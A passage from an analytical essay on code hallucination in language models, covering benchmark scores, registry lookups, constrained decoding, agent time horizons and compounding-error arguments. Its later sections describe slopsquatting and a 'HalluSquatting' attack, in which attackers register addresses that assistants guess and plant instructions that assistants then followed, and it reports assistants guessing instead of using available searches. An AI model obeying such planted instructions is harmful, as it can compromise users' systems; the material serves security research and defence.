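GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, and more than twice as many wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues found that among open models, whose sizes are public, accuracy rose with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall.

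The best scores have risen a lot since then. Claude 4.1 Opus led in November 2025 with a net score of 4.8. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 33, in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test. In September GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44. A new version of the test in October dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

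A leading model of 2026 can therefore know a great deal and still decline to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to. This is evidence against P4 if what's missing is awareness of one's limits. But it gives no evidence that greater size produced that awareness, because the developers of the top models don't publish the models' sizes and also changed how they train them.

Other results suggest that training matters more than size. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, although a model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found large differences between developers. On rare facts that the models didn't know, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a false answer 89% to 97% of the time, and Anthropic's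 Claude models did so 3% to 28% of the time.

However, a model that declines more questions can score lower. On one tier of the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. The successor's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which the paper attributes to its frequent refusals rather than a loss of knowledge.

None of these tests involves writing code. A model that declines to answer a question about NumPy's history may still invent a package when writing a script, where the user expects working code.

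### Is there room for every name?

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, suggests that models have far more space than they need to store all the real package names. A lack of space is therefore unlikely to be why they invent packages.

Take 4 million names, slightly fewer than npm has. A string of 20 random lower-case letters contains about 94 bits of information, and real names are shorter or more predictable, so 100 bits per name is generous. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Then:

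4,000,000 names × 100 bits = 400 million bits

400 million bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 200 million parameters

That is 0.2% of a model with 100 billion parameters. Adding PyPI's 857,000 names would raise the total only to about 240 million parameters.

The model has enough room for package names, but functions would take more. If every package had 100 functions and each function took another 100 bits, the total would be 20 billion parameters, or 20% of the model. Most packages are probably much smaller, but memorizing every API completely would still leave less room for everything else the model has to learn.

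The estimate of 2 bits comes from experiments in which every fact appeared many times during training, whereas an obscure package may appear only on its own registry page. *Predictable Confabulations* found that recall depends on how frequent a topic is as well as on the size of the model. GPT-4o's poor results on rare cloud functions fit this pattern. Larger models may need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, which would explain why they recall more even though smaller ones had unused capacity.

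Storing a name also doesn't guarantee that the model can produce it when needed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models for both storage and recall. As models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%. The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Reasoning helped much less in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, where it added about 2 points on average and nothing on the hardest questions.

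According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, recall is harder for less popular facts and also depends on the direction of the question. This could matter for packages because a registry page usually gives the name before describing what the package does, whereas a programmer describes the task and needs the name. A model might therefore recognise a real package but fail to recall its name from a description of the task, though nobody has tested this with package names.

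A model's training data can't include names published after training ends, whatever the model's size. If a model finished training in January and a user asks in April for a package released in March, the model can't determine from its training data whether the name is new or made up.

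## How many inventions can tools outside the model catch?

Looking up an unfamiliar name in a registry can show whether it is new or made up, which a model can't determine from memory. Such outside checks bear directly on P4, the premise that nothing anyone does to an LLM will supply what it lacks. They catch nonexistent package names very well and invented functions fairly well. They are much less effective against real packages that are wrong for the job and invented names that an attacker has since registered.

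Programmers depend on the same checks, so what a model recalls without tools is a poor measure of what a whole system can do.

### Running the code

Willison argues that invented names are the least harmful hallucinations, because an error appears as soon as somebody runs the code. The programmer can then fix the line or paste the error back into the chat, and an agent does this by itself. He calls running the code "a powerful form of fact checking for free". He worries more about mistakes that cause no error when the code runs.

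"As soon as" is a little too strong for Python, where a false method on a rarely used line can go unnoticed for months. But the check is cheap, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured what one round of it achieves. They gave failed code and its error to o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked for a repair. These are the results on BigCodeBench, in percent of all answers:

| Model that wrote the code | Code runs | Code passes the tests | Code fails with one of the four "invention" errors |
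|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6 → 82.6 | 46.0 → 47.2 | 7.5 → 6.2 |
| Claude 3 | 79.0 → 82.6 | 45.5 → 47.3 | 6.3 → 5.2 |
| Gemma2 2B | 50.6 → 77.5 | 10.0 → 20.0 | 22.2 → 9.6 |

The rates in the last column are converted from the published shares of errors, as the BigCodeBench rates were above. Invented features make up about the same share of the remaining errors as before, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues conclude that they are hard to repair. But that share can stay level while the number of errors falls, and for Gemma2 the rate of failures from invented features more than halved.

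For Gemma2, repair helped far more programs to run than to pass their tests. An error message shows that a name doesn't exist, but not which code would solve the task.

Agents can also do more than a single model can in one attempt. In the study by Le Quang and colleagues, Claude Code could run its tests and try again as needed, and nearly all of its Go tests eventually passed.

#### Is an easily caught error a bad sign?

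The software engineer Chris Krycho replied to Willison a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*. He accepts for the sake of argument that invented names are the least dangerous errors, but thinks this is a reason for more suspicion. A simple program can often check whether a method exists without running the code. Krycho argues that a tool that gets something this basic wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so programmers are right to lose confidence in it. He takes no position on whether LLMs can still be useful to experienced programmers.

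Krishna and colleagues found mixed correlations between inventing packages and low coding scores, which gives this link some support. But a fact that is easy to check can still be hard to remember. A model without tools can't check anything, so an invented name mainly shows a gap in its memory. Krycho's point applies more strongly to an assistant that could have looked the name up and didn't.

### Looking names up in the registry

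To check packages reliably, a tool has to collect the package names from the code, remove modules that come with the language, translate import names into registry names and look up the remaining names in the registry. If it skips the removal or the translation, it will reject correct code.

An old copy of the registry also causes false alarms. Churilov took 2,464 names missing from 2025 package lists and looked them up in the live registries. At least 161, about 7%, belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them.

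Even a perfect registry lookup covers only names that the code tries to use. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu and colleagues found that when a request contained a plausible false name, 77% of the resulting hallucinations would have caused an error when the code installed, imported or called something. Another 18% would have run normally, and no registry lookup would have caught them, because the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and attached the false name to it, for example in a comment or as the name of a function.

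### Supplying real names and asking for a review

Instead of checking names afterwards, developers can look up suitable packages first and add them to the request. This is called retrieval. They can also ask the model to review its own answer. Djire and colleagues tested both on their eight small models, with five retrieved packages per request and up to five rounds of review. The table gives the share of package names that were invented, as a plain average over the models:

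| Method | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Ruby (%) | Rust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 22.2 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Always choosing the likeliest token | 19.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| Self-review | 19.0 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 |
| Retrieval | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 |

Retrieval cut the rate by almost half in Python and by about two-thirds in Ruby and Rust, but raised it in JavaScript for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index or the way they searched it caused the increase. Jain and colleagues had a similar problem with cloud functions, where irrelevant documentation made GPT-4o worse at calls it could already write correctly.

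Self-review did no better on average than removing the randomness, which requires no extra computation. Results varied widely between models. In Python, self-review lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. A model that can't distinguish real names from invented ones can replace a good name with a bad one. Stronger models may well do better, since the best models in the benchmark by Erfanian and colleagues identified most false names.

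Spracklen and colleagues had tried both methods on the 2024 baseline, with modest results. According to *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24%, and self-review lowered CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 25.51%. In separate tests by the PackMonitor team, which is not the BOUND team, combining the two methods cut CodeLlama's rate from 6.27% to 1.30%, but the model also named only 231 packages instead of 1,004. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge may therefore come from the model naming fewer packages.

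### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it isn't an outside check, but it shows what the alternative costs. Spracklen and colleagues trained two models further on answers that contained no invented packages. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the results:

| Model | Invented names, before → after (%) | HumanEval score, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14 → 2.66 | 72.6 → 45.7 |
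| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28 → 10.27 | 18.3 → 4.3 |

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder lost more than a third of its coding score and CodeLlama lost more than three-quarters. The fine-tuned models also became worse at following instructions and often ignored the output format that PackMonitor's main test required. This damage is avoidable, since BOUND's much smaller edit left HumanEval scores almost unchanged.

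### Allowing only real names

PackMonitor, the system that gives the 2026 paper its title, prevents the model from finishing a false name at all. It relies on the fact that a registry is a finite list, and it works while the model is writing:

1. A parser follows the answer and does nothing until the model writes an install command, `pip install`.
2. From then on, the software compares the name so far with a list of 706,618 packages from PyPI.
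3. Before each choice, it sets the probability of a token to zero if no listed name could begin with the resulting text.
4. It lets the model end the name only if the text so far is a complete name on the list.

If no listed name begins with `sheet-ded`, the model can never produce that prefix. To save time, the software turns the list into a lookup structure once and reloads that structure for each request.

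The team tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 generated requests each. PackMonitor reduced the share of package names that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of less than 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores didn't change, but this test isn't very informative, because its problems hardly ever call for an install command.

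As long as the list is correct, the zero is guaranteed by construction, whichever model writes the answer. But it applies only to install commands. The parser treats an `import` line as ordinary code, so the same answer could still import `sheet_deduper`. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested agents or other places where programmers list packages, such as requirements files.

PackMonitor can also turn a harmless error into a hidden one. In one of the paper's examples, a model suggests `google-protobuf` when the real package is called `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, it can't delete it, so PackMonitor makes it finish with another real name that starts the same way. The installation then succeeds but delivers the wrong package, whereas without PackMonitor it would fail and the programmer would notice. The tests checked only whether names existed, so they don't measure how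 often this happens.

PackMonitor is a mixed result for the argument from invented code. It refutes P4 if the missing ability is writing only real package names, and it does so with old, small models. But it leaves the network unchanged, so the network gains no awareness of its own limits.

#### Functions are harder to restrict

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried the same idea on functions. They generated formal rules from each library's documentation and let three small models write only calls that fitted the rules. On ODEX, all three models produced fewer inventions. Qwen3 8B's invention rate fell from 6.0% to 4.4%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%. But on DS-1000, Gemma2 2B's invention rate rose from 10.4% to 12.6%. The average answer took about 35 seconds instead of 22.

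The trouble arises partly because documentation is incomplete, so the rules forbid some valid code, and partly because blocking a wrong call doesn't supply the right one. In one example, the rules stopped a model from using the outdated parameter `use_line_collection`. It wrote a call with valid parameters instead, but the plot was still wrong.

### Checking code without running it

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it, so they can check lines that tests never reach. Two common ones for Python, Mypy and Pyright, work out what type of object each variable holds and whether that type has the method the code calls.

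Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that the methods they tested found 14% to 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. They then went through samples of about 200 hallucinations per benchmark by hand. The figures for Mypy and Pyright together are lower, in percent of the sampled cases:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
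|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

Most of the catchable cases involve data whose type changes as the program runs. The tools also depend on incomplete descriptions of each library. For instance, NumPy's `np.random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional array. When a model passed it a list of pairs, the tools didn't flag the error because the description didn't include dimensions.

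False alarms are the other drawback. Only 34% of the GPT-4 answers to BigCodeBench that Pyright flagged contained an error. A programmer who had to check three flagged answers to find one error might soon turn the tool off.

The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of the best any static method could do. The estimate depends partly on the benchmarks, since about half of the sampled failures in BigCodeBench came from unclear tasks or the tests. It also applies only to Python, since compilers for Go and Rust already reject invented functions.

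### When the name is real but the package is wrong

None of the checks on names can catch an invented name that happens to match a real package. Dasu and colleagues describe a request for code to read waveform files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing `pywfm`. A package of that name exists on PyPI, but it dates from 2015 and is for a machine-learning method called factorization machines. The model had apparently made up a sensible name that somebody else was already using.

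`pywfm` would pass a registry lookup, PackMonitor would let the model write it, and the installation would succeed. The mistake would become apparent only when the code called a function that the package lacks. As a registry grows, invented names will match real packages by accident more often, so the measured rate of inventions will fall.

Djire and colleagues tried to measure usefulness separately. They wrote each request from the description of one real package, then collected the ten packages with the most similar descriptions, including the original. On average, only about 15% of the packages the models recommended were among those ten. This is a rough measure, because a useful package can have a very different description. Still, the result suggests that a low rate of invented names is weak evidence that the recommendations are useful.

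### When somebody has registered the invented name

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that an LLM invented, so a registry lookup misleads the user by confirming that the package exists. Security researchers have warned about this for years. According to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, Bar Lanyado found in June 2023 that LLMs often recommended libraries that didn't exist.

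Invented packages are more dangerous with agents because agents install packages themselves. The security company Trend Micro describes a coding agent that invented a Python package and tried to install it. The attempt failed because PyPI had no such package. If an attacker had registered the name, installing the package could have compromised the whole system. Running code to check it is therefore safe only in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable.

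The best-known case so far caused no reported harm. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that a researcher at Aikido Security found that instructions an AI system had written for agents referred to a nonexistent npm package called `react-codeshift`. The name seems to blend those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. People copied the instructions, and the name spread to 237 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Heath Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, dates this to January 2026.

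The researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and downloads followed. The downloads don't prove that agents or programmers were installing the package, because automated scanners and mirrors download many new packages. But the case shows how an invented name can persist beyond the answer it first appeared in.

#### How often does this happen?

Churilov's list of the names that all five models invent accidentally became public on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until November. This let him test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Using a method he had fixed in advance, he compared registrations of the published names with registrations of unpublished names that four of the five models had invented.

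He detected no effect. In the main comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. With groups this small, only a large effect would have shown up. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months.

Most of those 25 may be harmless. Researchers reserve names too, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the packages. At least one contained malware, which npm removed. He also found that the models still suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries deleted it.

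Registered names can also mislead methods that treat every name in the registry as real. Churilov cites a training method that uses registry lookups to label a model's package names as valid or invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method labels it as valid. Mynavi News therefore advises programmers to check a package's publisher, history and dependencies as well as its existence.

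### Assistants that can search but don't

A lookup helps only if the assistant performs it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, using coding assistants with their tools switched on. The study concerns GitHub repositories, whose addresses include the owner's name and the project's. Users often give only the project's name, so the assistant has to find or guess the owner.

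Without tools, six models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The gap is unsurprising, because many of the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. The researchers then asked assistants to download the ten newer projects:

| Assistant and model | Runs that included a web search (%) | Wrong addresses, of all addresses given (%) |
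|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 0 |
| Cursor CLI with four Gemini and GPT models | 59 to 99 | 1.5 to 8 |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 71.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 15 | 82 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct address every time it searched and never otherwise. In a larger experiment with three models in Cursor CLI, 93.4% of addresses were correct after a search, compared with 0.9% without one. The assistant skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address.

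Small changes in wording affected whether a model searched. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, but searched in 80% of runs when the user asked for a command that would do the same thing. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, searching in 95% of runs with the first wording and 10% with the second. This behaviour strengthens Krycho's objection. The models had a way to check and often guessed anyway, which looks more like a poor habit than a missing ability.

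Spira and colleagues call the resulting attack "HalluSquatting". An attacker registers an address that assistants tend to invent and puts instructions there for them to follow. The researchers registered one such address and tested six coding assistants under controlled conditions. In 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the test, the assistant downloaded the planted project and followed its instructions.

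Agents also invent names for "skills", which are add-ons that contain instructions for particular tasks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that some invented names recurred in almost eight out of ten runs. The researchers published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented, and Claude Code recommended it when they repeated the original request. Marketplace screening offers limited protection. Forkast reports that in June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several marketplace scanners in under an hour.

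According to Forkast, the HalluSquatting researchers mainly recommend making assistants search before they download anything. The application can enforce this for every request, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own guesses. Searching would not have solved every case in the study. For one project, about half of the addresses were wrong even with the wording that worked best elsewhere, because another project had a similar name and searching didn't distinguish between them.

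## Do occasional inventions stop these systems from finishing long or very hard work?

An error that slips past every check may do little harm in a ten-line script, but a long job has many more places for one to occur. Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher and critic of LLMs, has turned this worry into a short formula. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the model out of the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent of one another. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

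P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun presented the formula in a talk and concluded that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He accepts that training can reduce *e*, the chance of error at each token, but not that it can remove the problem. If he is right, P3 and P4 gain support, because long work would need almost every step to be right, and a model that writes one token after another could never do that.

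The formula also applies to larger steps, such as an agent's edits and commands. If 5% of the steps go wrong, a job of 100 steps succeeds with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the agent catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only 0.05% of the steps leave a lasting error, and the same job succeeds about 95% of the time.

| Errors caught and repaired | Lasting errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success drops to 50% |
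|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% | 1,386 steps |

Correction makes jobs about 100 times longer feasible without any change to the network. The success rate still falls as jobs get longer, and even the agent in the last row would finish a 10,000-step job less than 1% of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts the assumptions that errors are independent and that recovery from them is impossible. LeCun also questioned independence, calling it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

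The share of long jobs a model finishes depends heavily on whether its errors are independent. If a model makes no errors on half of its jobs, because they are familiar, and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the other half, its average error rate is still 5%. But it finishes about 50% of the 100-step jobs, instead of the 0.6% it would finish if every step had an independent 5% chance of error.

A system has to detect an error to recover from it. Outside checks catch an invented package far more easily than errors such as misreading what the user wanted, so if the system runs those checks, invented names should add very little to the errors that remain.

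### Time horizons and half-lives

Testing LeCun's argument on data requires tasks of very different lengths. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has such a collection, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task. METR averages their successful times (using the geometric mean) to get the task's length. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
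2. An agent makes six separate attempts at every task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, so METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

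The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple account of these curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t ÷ T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and it acts like a half-life. The formula is LeCun's, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

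Under this model, any agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

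Ord's model never fit the data perfectly. It predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than the 50% ones, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found them four to six times shorter.

### Why the half-life model fails

Claude Opus 4.5 departs much further from the constant-failure-rate model. On METR's original tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If its failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would imply about 9% success on 289-minute tasks, but the measured rate is 50%. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 had an even lower ratio, about 0.07.

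So as tasks get longer, the success rate falls more slowly than it would if the model's failure rate on short tasks simply compounded. There are at least two explanations.

One is that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall scale, and *k* describes how the risk changes over time. The risk falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If *k* = 1, the risk is constant, which gives Ord's curve. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 because of this result, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

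Ord is still puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its two horizons alone would imply a *k* of about 0.48, closer to the human value, and he had expected something like that. But the estimate from the full data was similar to those for other models. He suspects there is too little data on any one model.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. The 80% horizon is short because the agent soon fails many of the hard tasks, but the 50% horizon is much longer because it still completes nearly all the easy ones.

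*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate can always produce METR's kind of curve. Failure rates that rise during a task could produce it just as well. The curve alone therefore can't establish Hamilton's and Ord's conclusion that the risk declines during a task.

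#### What repeated attempts add

METR runs every task several times, so its data also show whether an agent fails at random or on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding across models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

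This is evidence against the idea that random slips decide the outcome. If occasional invented functions were the usual cause of failure on long tasks, most of those tasks would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A false name that a model produces every time could still cause constant failure, and many of the invented packages in the 2024 baseline did recur. But an agent that runs its code would usually discover that such a name is false. It seems more likely that each model can do only some kinds of task.

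Zhao uses the repeated attempts to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the risk falls during the task, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it is shorter. For the median leading model, the equivalent was about 1.3 hours in METR's older data and 1.4 in the newer data, which suggests that the risk rises.

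A rising risk would support LeCun's argument, since it could mean that early mistakes cause later ones. But it could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. The result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that long tasks are not harder per minute than short ones. When the analysis included only the newer tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clearly rising risk. Settling this would require an experiment that gives agents the same task at several lengths.

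### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks, the human times for them are often guesses, and the best models now solve nearly everything in the collection. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

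When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Any precise time horizon above 16 hours is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. So the data are more reliable for estimating the speed of progress than the length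 of work a given model can do.

The speed at which AI time horizons grow may also be somewhat misleading. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI grows with the time it takes a human, and found almost no growth between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

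#### Nobody knows the 99% horizon

A critic could reply that a 50% success rate is no use for important work. METR publishes nothing beyond 80%, because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the existing curves is no substitute. These are the 99% horizons that three curves imply for Opus 4.5, given its measured horizons:

| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
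| Constant failure rate, from the 50% horizon | 4 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, through both horizons | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, through both horizons | 2.5 seconds |

We can learn little about Opus 4.5 from the last two, since hardly any real task takes a person seven seconds, but they show how quickly the estimates diverge beyond the range of the data. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for the same reason.

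Marcus's argument could still hold if superhuman capability has to include human-level reliability, because the time horizons don't show that LLMs have it. But people also fail at these tasks. In the original paper, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% on tasks of 12 hours. The people tested were contractors who were new to each project and working against the clock, so professionals in their own jobs probably do better. Still, if P3 requires a system that never fails on long work, skilled humans don't meet that standard either.

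### Very hard work with a reliable check

Some projects by LLM-based systems are far longer than anything in METR's collection. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that 16 Claude agents, working in parallel, wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C. The compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a processor can execute, could build a version of the Linux operating system kernel that starts up.

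A compiler can do that and still have bugs, so the project doesn't pass Marcus's test of a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Compilers are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can compile existing programs and see whether they run. Within those limits, the project is strong evidence that occasional inventions don't make large programs impossible, because a program of 100,000 lines contains very many names, and a single false one in the wrong place can prevent it from building.

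There may be a more extreme case in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

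This is a commentator's secondhand account, and number theorists would need to confirm a claim this large, including by checking that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz also credits Claude and Alpoge together, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

If the claim holds, it is a very direct counterexample to the compounding argument. Suppose a model made an error in only one line in a million and nobody checked its work. By LeCun's formula, it would get all 17.4 million lines right about once in 36 million tries. But Lean rejects an invalid step and the model can then try another, so errors don't accumulate, even though the model may still make them very often.

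Both cases count against P3 if what LLMs lack is the ability to write without inventing things. They provide less evidence about work that no program can check.

### When the agent has to judge its own work

The checks in the examples above came from outside the agent and were hard to pass with bad work. An agent usually has to decide for itself when it has finished, and many agents stop too soon. Lyu and colleagues studied this by having agents rebuild entire programs from scratch. In ProgramBench, one of their two sources of tasks, the agent can run the original program and compare its behaviour with its own version's, but it can't see the tests used to score its work.

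A single agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, typically stopped as soon as its own checks passed, although many of the hidden tests still failed. The results on one hard task, a tool for managing the structure of databases, show how much this matters:

| Setup | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to explore the original program first | 75 |
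| GPT-5.6 Sol, allowed to delegate to parallel copies | 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88 |

Adding one sentence of instructions raised the same model's score by 28 points. The newer model worked longer before it stopped, and delegating added only two points to its score. This is a single task, but the results suggest that the share of errors an agent catches, which matters so much in the compounding formula, depends heavily on how hard the agent looks for them.

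Long sessions caused a different problem. On three hard tasks with budgets of up to 20 hours, an agent that stayed in one conversation kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. An easy remedy was to replace it periodically with a fresh session that saw the code but not the old conversation, which led to faster early progress on all three tasks. LeCun's formula doesn't cover this problem, because the agent gets stuck rather than making a fatal error at some step.

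Agents still rarely finish a program completely. In earlier results that Lyu and colleagues cite, no model had passed every test on any ProgramBench task, and the best agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average in NL2Repo, which supplies only a written description of the program. Partial scores show better how close the agents come, because a program that fails one hidden test in a thousand counts as unfinished if it must pass every test.

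#### Upgrading software again and again

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) comes closer to the situation LeCun describes, because mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Agents had to update nine real Python packages through 12 chains of successive versions, 155 upgrades in all. Each upgrade started from the code the agent had produced in the previous one.

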